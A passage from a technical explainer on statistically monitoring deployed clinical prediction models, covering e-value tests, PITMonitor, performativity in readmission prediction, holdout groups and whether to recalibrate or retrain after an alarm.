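She passes $20 in the fourth month, a month before the CUSUM's alarm. The average delay is roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average gain in the logarithm of her capital per case. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% limit and a gain of 0.05 per observation lead to a delay of about 92 observations. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the gain is only 0.0021 per patient, so the delay with a 5% limit is about 1,400 patients, or nearly three months.

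A wrong guess about the new risk doesn't affect the guarantee, but it can make the bets useless. If the true risk were 11%, the gambler's bets on 12% would earn so little that she would need about nine years to reach $20. She can avoid this by dividing her capital among several guesses, or by using past outcomes to choose her next bets.

### The price of a late start

The gambler was lucky to start betting in the month the risk rose. If she had started two years earlier, while the predictions were still sound, she would typically have had less than a billionth of a dollar left when the risk rose to 12%, and would then have needed about 26 months to reach $20.

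The usual solution is to divide the initial dollar among many gamblers and have one start each month. The gambler who starts in month $t$ gets $1/(t(t+1))$ of the dollar, so the first gets 1/2 and the second 1/6. These shares add up to the full dollar, so Ville's inequality still applies to the gamblers' combined capital. If the risk rises after two sound years, the gambler who starts then has 1/650 of a dollar and needs about nine months to reach $20. If it rises after ten sound years, the gambler who starts then needs about twelve months. The CUSUM takes about five months in either case.

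Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, also note that methods that limit false alarms indefinitely by raising their thresholds over time are slow to detect a late change, because the threshold is already high by then. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that some of this delay is unavoidable. With a lifetime limit on false alarms, even the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

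### Calibrated or merely unchanged

The gambler above tests whether the stated probabilities are right. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops tests of this kind for weather forecasts. In its example, a forecaster updates her model and plans to check its calibration after a year. If she looks after six months and sees a strong bias, an ordinary test is no longer valid, because she chose when to stop after seeing the data. If she waits the full year, a later bias in the opposite direction may cancel the first one. A test based on e-values remains valid even if she checks every day.

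The method scores each prediction by the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the actual outcome. If the system gave an 80% chance of a hospital stay shorter than the one that occurred, the score is 0.8. A calibrated system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method tests for departures from that spread by betting against it.

The test is stricter when outcomes arrive late. For forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, with $h$ above 1, the evidence has to reach $e \ln(h)/\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha$, where $e$ is about 2.72. With $\alpha = 0.05$, daily predictions about the next 30 days raise the threshold from 20 to about 185.

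*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which tests a different claim, that calibration hasn't changed. It ranks each new score among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. PITMonitor bets that new ranks will fall where past ranks have been most common and spreads its capital over possible starting times in the same shares as above.

PITMonitor tests for changes in calibration, so it would have nothing to detect if a system had always stated 10% when the risk was 13%. A test of calibration would eventually raise an alarm. A hospital that has examined a system's small errors and accepted them should therefore monitor for change, while one that is checking a vendor's claims should test calibration.

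### PITMonitor and the older detectors

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from River, a free software library. The best known is ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of a window of recent data and drops the older part when their averages differ too much. In each of 10,000 trials, a neural network made predictions on 2,500 artificial cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor had a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%.

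| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Average delay in cases, abrupt change | Gradual change | Partial change that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

The other four detectors (KSWIN, Page-Hinkley, EDDM and HDDM_W) gave false alarms in more than 90% of runs. PITMonitor and ADWIN caught every kind of change in every run where they hadn't already given a false alarm. HDDM_A caught the partial change in only about half of all runs, and DDM caught it in about a fifth.

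ADWIN clearly did best in this test. PITMonitor's advantage is that its limit on false alarms holds for any length of monitoring, while ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate applies to 2,500 cases. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at the same rate, about 30% of sound systems would have had at least one after 100,000 cases. This is an extrapolation, since Farran didn't test streams that long.

The comparison also put some of the lower-scoring methods at a disadvantage. All seven ran on the library's default settings, untuned for this data. Four of them need a yes-or-no error signal, so Farran counted any error above the training median as a mistake, which meant that even a sound model counted as wrong about half the time.

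Tuning a detector to avoid false alarms can make it miss real changes. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) looked for settings at which several detectors gave no false alarms on unchanging data. None of the settings he tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. With settings that did, Page-Hinkley missed every change in one family of test streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of the same changes. Oda used only ten runs of each kind and was promoting a detector of his own. But Li, working on different data, also found that a carefully tuned Page-Hinkley test kept false alarms within its budget but caught a real change in the grader only 8% of the time.

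PITMonitor has several weaknesses. With the partial change, it needed more than three quarters of the available cases to raise an alarm. It is also weak at detecting changes after a long stable period, because thousands of old ranks dominate its betting pattern and new scores soon stop looking unusual as they join the comparison group. Farran suggests resetting the pattern periodically. PITMonitor also reacts to any lasting change, including an improvement, so it might well raise an alarm if the hospital successfully recalibrated its system. Staff would then have to look at the scores to see whether calibration had improved or worsened.

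### When the guarantee doesn't hold

Ville's inequality requires the bets to be fair when nothing is wrong. PITMonitor's bets are fair only if scores from a sound system behave like independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and real data often don't behave that way.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a similar monitor on five real series, including weather, traffic and electricity data. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial scores that met the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

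Some of the 135 may have reflected real changes, since nobody had established that the series were stable. But when Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data with no change, it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The system continually adjusted its forecasts, so its scores depended on its own earlier corrections. The alarms also did harm, because each one triggered a larger adjustment. On the weather data, the total error of one forecasting model rose from 0.36 to about 3.

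A hospital could have this problem even without self-adjusting software. Suppose the true risk is 12% in the four winter months and 9% in the rest of the year, so the average matches the stated 10%. A gambler who started betting on 12% each December would typically multiply her money by about 67 by the end of March. The stated 10% is wrong in winter, but the hospital may already know that and not want an alarm every year. It could include the season in the predictions, or at least run the monitor on a few past years that staff consider normal and count the alarms before relying on the 5%.

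### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses the same bets to guarantee a minimum average number of checks before a false alarm, instead of a lifetime limit. A new gambler starts with one dollar at every check, and the alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined capital reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars. After $t$ checks they have brought in $t$ dollars, and fair bets can't raise their average combined capital above that. If the threshold is 1,000 dollars, a sound system will therefore run for at least 1,000 checks on average before a false alarm.

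If $L_t$ is the multiplier for month $t$, the combined capital is

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})L_t$$

In the five months above, it goes from $1.90 to $15, $9, $99 and $350. A threshold of $120 guarantees an average of at least ten years between false alarms, and here it triggers the alarm in the fifth month. A late change is no harder to detect, because each new gambler starts with as much money as the first.

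The guarantee is conservative. The corresponding bound for the readmission CUSUM would guarantee an average of only about 133 months between upward false alarms, when the actual average is about 550. A hospital that can calculate the CUSUM's run length directly therefore gains little from an e-detector.

E-detectors are more useful when nobody knows how results are distributed while a system is working properly. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margins over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or less to above +1. With a guaranteed average of 1,000 games between false alarms, the e-detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

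### Which guarantee suits which operator

The average run length is the better choice for most hospitals, because an occasional false alarm does less harm than a slower alarm that leaves more patients with wrong predictions. When staff have fixed weekly time for follow-up, Martin and colleagues' limit for a moving window fits their problem more directly.

A lifetime limit makes sense when one false alarm would be very damaging and hard to undo. A regulator whose alarm would remove a product from hundreds of hospitals might accept several extra months of delay to lower the risk of a false alarm. Even then, a limit that covers only the product's expected life may be enough, and its threshold doesn't have to keep rising.

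Someone who monitors hundreds of models usually cares more about the share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that no method with a finite average run length can keep this share low in every situation. If nothing has changed and staff report at the first alarm, everything they report is false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose letting the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. A company that accepts an expected false share of 10% and plans to monitor for 100 months would set the permitted error rate at 0.1% per month. One of the paper's methods also lowers the threshold when several models show signs of change at once, so it can catch more real changes than a method that judges each model alone.

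Lifetime limits are hardest to keep for systems that staff often repair. As Oda notes, the guarantee covers only the period up to an alarm, and restarting the monitor with the same 5% adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total at 5%, the operator has to divide that 5% among all periods, including those after future restarts, for example by giving the $r$th period a share proportional to $1/r^2$. The capital needed for an alarm is then about $33 in the first period, $132 in the second and $3,300 in the tenth.

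## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Every chart described so far treats the gap between predictions and outcomes as the system's error. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. But a hospital predicts readmissions so that its staff can prevent some of them. If a nurse calls a patient because the predicted risk is high, and the call prevents a readmission, the outcome counts against a prediction that was correct and useful.

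Researchers call it performativity when people act on a prediction and so change the outcome it was about. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to get antibiotics. It is doubtful whether an operator of such a system should put a tolerance band around the raw gap between predicted and actual outcomes.

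### A useful system that looks wrong

Suppose the hospital's system now predicts a 30% risk of readmission for 100 of the month's 500 patients and a 5% risk for the other 400. Both figures are the risk without follow-up after discharge. Nurses follow up with the 100 high-risk patients, which halves their risk.

| Situation | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions correct, no follow-up | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
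| Predictions correct, follow-up of the 100 | 50 | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| Untreated risk of the 100 doubles to 60%, follow-up of the 100 | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

A count of 35 is 2.4 standard deviations below the prediction and under the hospital's lower limit of 37. If the count stayed at 35, the downward CUSUM would raise an alarm in the third month. The system would also seem to rank patients less well, with an AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.72.

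The hospital's policy is to recalibrate after such an alarm or explain why not. Recalibrating would lower the stated risk of the 100 patients to 15%. If nurses call only patients at 20% or above, they would stop calling these patients, and 30 of the 100 would return instead of 15. The next recalibration would then raise the stated risk back to 30%, and the calls would resume.

If the untreated risk of the 100 patients doubles, the chart triggers no alert. Patients in each risk group return at exactly the predicted rate, so the calibration slope and the ECE look perfect too. But 15 more patients return each month than before, and the nurses get no warning that these patients may need more than a phone call.

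The hospital could make 35 its new target. That would reveal the doubling, but the chart would then depend on the nurses as well as the system. If a staff shortage halved the number of calls, readmissions would rise to about 42 even if the predictions were just as accurate.

The distortion can be large. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model of patient deterioration and simulated doctors treating more of the patients it flagged, with increasing success. The model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions hadn't changed. It looked worse than random guessing because the remaining bad outcomes were mostly among patients it hadn't flagged. The 0.24 figure assumes that doctors treat nearly all flagged patients and that treatment nearly always works, so few real systems would look that bad.

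### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a prediction can also make a harmful system look accurate. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give the example of a lender that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Doctors who expect a patient to die may choose palliative care over a treatment that could have saved the patient. The way the outcome is defined can have the same effect. If the outcome is readmission, for instance, emergency doctors may be quicker to readmit someone the system has rated high-risk.

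A tolerance band can't catch a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, because the prediction comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies exactly which models stay accurate after deployment while doing harm. It also finds that a drop in a model's ranking ability can be a sign that the model is helping.

An operator can test for performativity directly. Gower-Winter and Krempl assign predictions at random before a model goes into use and check whether the outcomes differ. If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the event rates after the two possible predictions and $\bar\alpha$ is their average, the number of cases needed in each group, at the 5% significance level, is

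$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

If follow-up cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, the formula gives about 60 patients per group. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling the groups to 120 would raise the chance of detection to about 80%. If follow-up cut the risk only to 27%, the formula would give over 1,700 patients per group, or nearly three years of high-risk discharges. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases like this, where the available sample is too small to reveal the effect.

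### A gap for each treatment

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies almost the same problem as the running example. A system predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, and the doctor decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. In the paper's causal model, the doctor's choice depends on the patient's characteristics, the system's prediction and outside factors such as the system's recent record. The patient's characteristics and the doctor's choice then affect whether the patient is readmitted.

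Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with a follow-up appointment and one without, and the hospital sees only one of them. The system therefore gives two risks, which in the running example would be 30% without follow-up and 15% with it. If the hospital compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received, it expects 35 readmissions and sees 35. When the risk without follow-up doubles, it sees 50 and has reason to investigate.

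Feng and colleagues consider three definitions of acceptable performance. The simplest requires the average positive and negative predictive values to stay above fixed thresholds for each treatment. The positive predictive value is the share of patients classed as likely to return who do return, and the negative predictive value is the share classed as unlikely to return who don't. The second definition applies the same requirement to each of several subgroups chosen beforehand.

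The strictest definition is that the system must not be overconfident by more than a tolerance $\delta$ for anyone. Write $\hat f(x,a)$ for the stated risk of a patient with characteristics $x$ under treatment $a$, and $Y(a)$ for the outcome under that treatment. The condition is

$$s(x,a)\left[\hat f(x,a) - P(Y(a)=1 \mid x)\right] \le \delta$$

where $s$ is 1 if the stated risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below. A low stated risk may therefore be too low by at most $\delta$, and a high one too high by at most $\delta$.

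With $\delta$ at 2 percentage points, the untreated risk of the hospital's 100 patients could rise to 32% and that of the other 400 to 7%. The second increase is much larger in relative terms and would bring eight more readmissions a month, compared with two from the first. A single $\delta$ is therefore loosest for the larger group. The condition also ignores overestimates because they err on the side of caution, so the system would pass if it stated 30% when the untreated risk was 20%.

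### Six charts compared

Each definition can use either ordinary records, in which doctors choose the treatment, or data from patients the hospital assigns to a treatment at random. This gives six procedures, all versions of the CUSUM.

The charts of predictive values use weighting to estimate how many patients would be readmitted without follow-up. Suppose nurses reach 80 of the 100 high-risk patients, and six of the other 20 return. Each of those 20 stands for five patients, so the estimate for all 100 without follow-up is 30 readmissions. Adding 20 from the low-risk group gives 50, as predicted. But relying on so few patients raises the standard deviation of the total from 6.3 to 11.1. If nurses reached 95 of the 100, the standard deviation would be 21. If they reached all 100, weighting would be impossible because no high-risk patients would have gone without follow-up.

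Weighting also requires that the 20 resemble the 80 in every unrecorded factor that affects their risk. If nurses had skipped patients who seemed well, perhaps only three of the 20 would return. The weighted total would then be 35, and a correct system would again look wrong.

The overconfidence chart needs no weights, because it adds up each patient's error under the treatment they received, minus $\delta$. If risks double among the 100 followed-up patients, their 15 extra readmissions, less $\delta$ for each patient, add 13 to the chart each month. A chart of all 500 patients would gain only 5, so Feng and colleagues also run the chart on subgroups.

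| Definition | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised treatment | Detection in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment; no unrecorded reasons for treatment affect the outcome | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | Weaker than the overconfidence chart |
| Subgroup predictive values | Same as for averages | Same as for averages | Sometimes better and sometimes worse than averages |
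| No overconfidence beyond $\delta$ | No unrecorded reasons for treatment affect the outcome | None | Strongest throughout |

With ordinary records, the two charts of predictive values also need a preliminary study of who gets which treatment.

In the simulations, each chart had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients, or eight months at the example hospital. The tolerance was 2 percentage points. After patient 500, the risk changed by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected everyone, a subgroup that the charts tracked, or one that they didn't. It applied either with or without follow-up.

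The overconfidence chart had its largest advantage when the change was small or affected few patients. It had this advantage even though the comparison favoured the other charts, because the limits for the predictive values were more sensitive than those definitions required. A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected the change fastest when it affected the whole population. This was partly luck, since deploying the system had already lowered the apparent positive predictive value. In other settings the naive chart was among the slowest.

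Randomising sped up detection when risks changed for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when risks changed for patients without, because ordinary care left more patients without follow-up. It made little difference for the overconfidence chart, so Feng and colleagues consider using that chart with ordinary records a reasonable choice for the readmission system.

That advice depends on whether the system's two risk estimates correctly reflect the effect of treatment. Ansari and colleagues object that most published models weren't built to estimate treatment effects. If doctors used to follow up mainly with the sickest patients, a model trained on their records may learn that follow-up is associated with readmission. It might then give a higher risk with a follow-up call than without one, which would mislead anyone comparing the two.

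An earlier case study covers a milder outcome, nausea and vomiting after surgery. In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) suggest that hospitals might agree to randomise anti-nausea drugs, since the condition isn't life-threatening. In a smaller simulation, the overconfidence chart again did best. They found that randomising protects better against the longest delays, while ordinary records are more convenient and work about as well if the worst case is unlikely. They also warn that staff may be more likely to record nausea in patients the system has rated high-risk, and randomising the drugs wouldn't fix this.

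### Watching only untreated patients

A simpler remedy is to leave out everyone who received the extra treatment. But the overall readmission rate of the rest is a poor measure because it depends on whom the nurses call. The untreated patients' average risk is 6.2% if the nurses call 80 of the 100 high-risk patients and 7.8% if they call only 50, even though nobody's untreated risk has changed.

In their 2024 paper on performativity, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues instead compare outcomes among untreated patients with the same stated risk. They prove that this is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same stated risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The second is that any bias stays constant over time. For example, suppose nurses don't treat patients who seem well, so untreated patients with a stated risk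 of 30% really have a 20% risk. If their risk later rose to 30%, the 10-point change would still be detectable.

The main advantage of charting only untreated patients, rather than weighting, is that no one has to estimate the chance of treatment. When simulated doctors trusted the model highly, a weighted chart never detected the fault, even though the researchers had given it the true chances of treatment. The chart of untreated patients did better but also became slower to detect the fault, because the fault was worst among high-risk patients and doctors left few of them untreated. When the fault affected the lowest-risk patients as much as the highest-risk, trust made little difference. In another simulation, a naive chart of the model's errors gave far too many false alarms after doctors began to trust the model more.

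The researchers also ran their chart on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The pandemic had changed who came for surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so a real loss of calibration is plausible. But the chart had a 20% chance of a false alarm, and nobody knows whether the assumption about treatment decisions held.

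### Adding back the prevented events

Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events the system has prevented and add them back. For flagged patients, the corrected event rate is

$$\text{Rate without the system} = \text{observed rate} - \frac{\text{effect of the system}}{\text{share of patients flagged}}$$

In the running example, 15% of the flagged patients return. Follow-up lowers their risk by 15 points, and they make up a fifth of all patients, so the system's effect on the overall rate is −3 points. The corrected rate is $15 + 3/0.2 = 30\%$, which matches the prediction. If the untreated risk doubled and the hospital still assumed a 15-point effect, the correction would give 45% instead of the true 60%. Though too low, that estimate would still be far enough from the predicted 30% to prompt a review.

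This method detects changes in the system, as the charts do, and also estimates how well the system performs. It requires a sound estimate of the effect of follow-up, and it assumes the system influences staff only through its alerts. An unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients would bias the result in proportion to the number of extra treatments the system causes. The bias is therefore small when a fixed number of intensive-care beds limits treatment, because the system then changes who gets a bed but not how many patients do.

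In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures stayed close to the truth, while the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by as much as 65%. However, the simulated doctors never used information hidden from the model, so the simulations left out the hidden differences most likely to spoil the estimate in practice.

### Withholding the score at random

The most reliable remedy is a holdout, a random group of patients whose scores staff don't see. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because staff chose not to treat them.

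If the readmission system held out 10 of its 100 high-risk patients each month, it would have 40 held-out patients after four months. At a 30% risk, 12 should return, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If the risk had doubled, 24 would return, and the fault would be obvious. A rise to 36% would add only two or three readmissions, too few to distinguish from chance. If none of the held-out patients got follow-up, the holdout would cause about 18 extra readmissions a year.

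In practice, some held-out patients would get follow-up anyway, because staff can still treat them on their own judgment. The holdout therefore measures risk under ordinary care without the score, which may be lower than risk without follow-up. The hospital must define the prediction as this same risk, or a correct system may seem to overestimate it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues designed holdouts mainly to provide clean data for retraining. They estimate the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gives a holdout of about 10,300 pregnancies in which the score is withheld, and another gives about 13,300. Both sizes lead to nearly the same expected number of cases, so the exact size hardly matters. They recommend erring on the large side,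 because a holdout that is too small can make the next version of the score much worse for everyone.

Some researchers argue that it can be unethical not to have a holdout, because the whole population would then get inaccurate scores. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept this only for some systems. A Scottish score predicts emergency admissions over the next year, and family doctors treat it as one consideration among many. Withholding that score from a holdout group probably does little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients who may need treatment at once, and Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

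The usual justification for a randomised trial, that doctors don't know which treatment is better, doesn't apply to a score that is known to help. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients and bias the results. Assigning whole hospitals at random gives everyone in one hospital the same care but makes care unequal between hospitals. Chislett and colleagues also note that a wrong score usually does more harm where patients suffer more harm without a score. This makes holdouts hardest to justify where accurate scores matter most.

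The readmission hospital could reduce the harm by randomising only patients close to the threshold for a call, who benefit least from being called, but it would then learn little about its highest-risk patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of remedies for performativity, cites readmission models as a case where holdouts are difficult to carry out.

Researchers have randomised access to a score in ordinary care. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial that introduced an emergency-admission score to Welsh family doctors in random order to measure the score's benefits. But nobody seems to have published a test of the monitoring methods in this section on a live system whose predictions were guiding treatment. One reason is probably the lack of routine monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and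 colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning the outcome. When a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Suppose a model gives 300 of 1,000 applicants a 20% risk of default and the lender refuses them all. If their true risk is 8%, the lender loses good customers and applicants miss out on loans they would probably have repaid. A tolerance band on the approved loans won't detect this error, because it includes no data on the refused applicants.

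Weighting can't help, because none of the 300 had any chance of approval. Following the refused applicants wouldn't settle whether the model was right either. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that a refusal can itself push an applicant towards insolvency, so a later bankruptcy doesn't prove that the prediction was correct.

The lender can find out by approving some of these applicants at random. If it lent to 100 of them and the model was correct, about 20 would default, with a standard deviation of 4. If the true risk was 8%, about eight would default. The lender can work out beforehand what 20 defaults would cost and decide whether the information is worth it.

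Medicine has a similar problem, known as verification bias, when a test result determines who gets a biopsy. If doctors biopsy only the patients an AI system flags, the cancers it misses don't appear among the biopsy results, so its sensitivity looks higher than it is. Random biopsies of unflagged patients would reveal the misses, but they would also put many healthy people through an invasive procedure.

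## From alarm to decision

When 65 patients come back in a month instead of the expected 50, the hospital's chart raises an alarm and someone has to decide what to do. People disagree about how much of that decision to fix in advance. The Basel rules attach a penalty to each zone, and software can retrain a model the same night without human approval. An automatic response is fast and leaves no room to argue against acting. But 65 readmissions can come from a fault in the records, a cut in home care or bad luck, and a response that suits one cause can do harm under another. Recalibrating the model to 13% is right if the town has cut home care, but if the month was just unlucky, it gives every new patient a wrong risk estimate.

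It seems sensible to automate the start of a review, and perhaps a temporary pause, but to leave the model unchanged until someone has looked for the cause.

### Finding the cause

A reviewer at the hospital could work through the possible causes in this order:

| Cause | Example behind the 65 readmissions | Check | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Planned returns for chemotherapy now count as readmissions | Read the records of the patients who returned | Correct the data and count again |
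| Changed population | More patients are over 75, and the system ignores age | Compare return rates within each age group with earlier years | Retrain with age included |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | The town has cut home care | The same comparison | Recalibrate, or retrain if only some groups have changed |
| Changed use | Nurses reach fewer of the patients they should call | Count the calls | Restore the calls |
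| Chance | None | Wait for the next month's count | Leave the system alone |

The first check is of the data, because every later check relies on them. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes Control Tower, a model at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that estimates which inpatients need palliative care. Most of its errors were data problems that came from technical infrastructure, such as a database that stopped responding during nightly updates. One problem looked more like a change in medicine, because recorded tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, gradually became rarer. The clinic had in fact adopted a new laboratory code for the test, and the model's training data did not include that code. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model.

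A new mix of patients doesn't by itself make a good model wrong. If the readmission system took age into account, its average prediction would rise with the share of older patients. A discrepancy appears only if the system leaves out the characteristic that changed, or was already wrong about the group that has grown. If a larger share of over-75s has pushed the average risk from 10% to 12%, raising everyone's predictions to average 12% corrects the total but leaves the predictions wrong for both age groups.

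If return rates have risen within the groups, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Recalibration is enough if the odds have risen by about the same factor for everyone, but not if, say, a new drug has halved the risk for heart patients only, because lowering every prediction would understate the risk for people who don't take the drug.

The reviewer considers chance last because no record can confirm it. A reviewer who starts there can explain away almost any single alarm, since even a sound system has 65 or more readmissions about one month in 55. The next month's count is a fair test because it wasn't used to raise the alarm. If the hospital treats a count of 58 or more as confirmation, it will wrongly confirm the alarm 13% of the time when the true risk is still 10%, and wrongly dismiss it 16% of the time when the risk has risen to 13%.

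Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give hospitals a longer list of causes with a remedy for each. When a disease becomes more or less common, they suggest recalibrating first and retraining if necessary. When a hospital changes its diagnosis codes, they would retrain a model only if nobody can translate its data from the old codes. For unexpected events such as a new disease, their remedies include switching the model off for a time. Whatever the cause, switching a model off makes sense when its predictions could do serious harm before anyone can fix it.

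### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration estimates only one or two new numbers, while retraining re-estimates every number in the model and needs more outcomes to do it well. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared the two on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. The death rate fell to 13.2% among the 10,948 patients of the next six years. They updated the model after each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's.

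| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate the intercept each quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope each quarter | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Let statistical tests choose the update each quarter | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Retrain each quarter on that quarter alone | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
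| Retrain each quarter on the last eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Models retrained on a single quarter ranked patients worse than the untouched model did. A quarter had about 60 deaths and the model had 15 numbers to estimate, which left about four deaths per number. The slope of 0.02 means that whether the retrained models predicted high or low risk had almost nothing to do with who died. With eight quarters of data, or about 480 deaths, retraining matched recalibration but never beat it. The statistical tests led to changes in only 12 of the 24 quarters, but five of those changes were full retraining, which probably explains the tests' poor result.

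None of these updates made the model predict well, since an AUROC of 0.6 is not far above guessing. The study's setup also favored frequent updating more than real conditions would. A hospital has to wait a year to learn whether a patient survived the year, so it couldn't use the outcomes of one quarter's patients to correct its predictions for the next quarter's.

Outcomes came faster in the COVID-19 pandemic. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, predicted whether patients at 12 New York hospitals would survive 28 days. After every 500 new patients, their software checked calibration on the latest 2,000. It updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk (the integrated calibration index) passed 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Chance alone moves the death rate among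 2,000 such patients by only about 0.7 points, so the limit was well above chance variation.

Over 25,677 later patients, the average gap was 0.119 for the original model and 0.016 for the recalibrated one. Ranking hardly changed. The simplest update, a new intercept, reduced the gap to 0.021, probably because the main change was so uniform. The share of patients who died fell from 23% in the early data to 11% in the later data, and this 12-point drop almost exactly matches the original model's average gap. Retraining did about as well as recalibration (0.014), as expected with 2,000 patients per update, and the researchers chose recalibration because it needs fewer patients.

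A sliding window delays the response to a sudden change, because most of the patients in it predate the change. If every prediction suddenly became 12 points too high, the next check would show an average error of about 3 points, since only a quarter of the window would be new. A 6-point error would take 1,000 patients to reach the limit, and a 4-point error would take 1,500. Levy and colleagues also searched for the window size and limit that worked best, but a hospital at the start of an epidemic has no data for such a search.

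Recalibration can't account for something new, such as a vaccine. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated a new treatment that reached elderly patients first. When there was little new data, Bayesian updating, which starts from the old model's numbers and adjusts them to fit the new outcomes, ranked patients best. They then tested the methods on British family doctors' records, predicting who would catch COVID-19 and die of it. Few patients did, and no method was best on every measure.

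### When retraining does harm

Retraining can go wrong when a change is temporary, as well as when there are too few outcomes. Tanner and colleagues warn that a model retrained on an unusual period can fit that period and fail afterwards. Based on the New York figures, a hospital that had retrained on patients from the first wave, when 23% died, and then left the model alone would later have predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred.

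Retraining can also hide a data fault, such as the readmissions missing from the hospital's records. If the Mayo Clinic's model had retrained itself while troponin results were going missing, it would have learned what a missing result predicts and treated patients with valid tests as if they had not been tested. Faust and colleagues give this as a reason against models that update continuously.

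Successful use is a danger too, since retraining on outcomes that nurses' calls have improved can put an end to the calls.

### A rule that chooses the response

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) proposes drift-triggered reliability control (DTRC), a rule that makes the choice automatically. Once a year it measures input drift, AUROC and ECE. If drift is low, it does nothing. If drift is moderate, it recalibrates only if ECE has passed a limit. If drift is severe, it retrains, and also recalibrates if either AUROC or ECE has crossed its limit.

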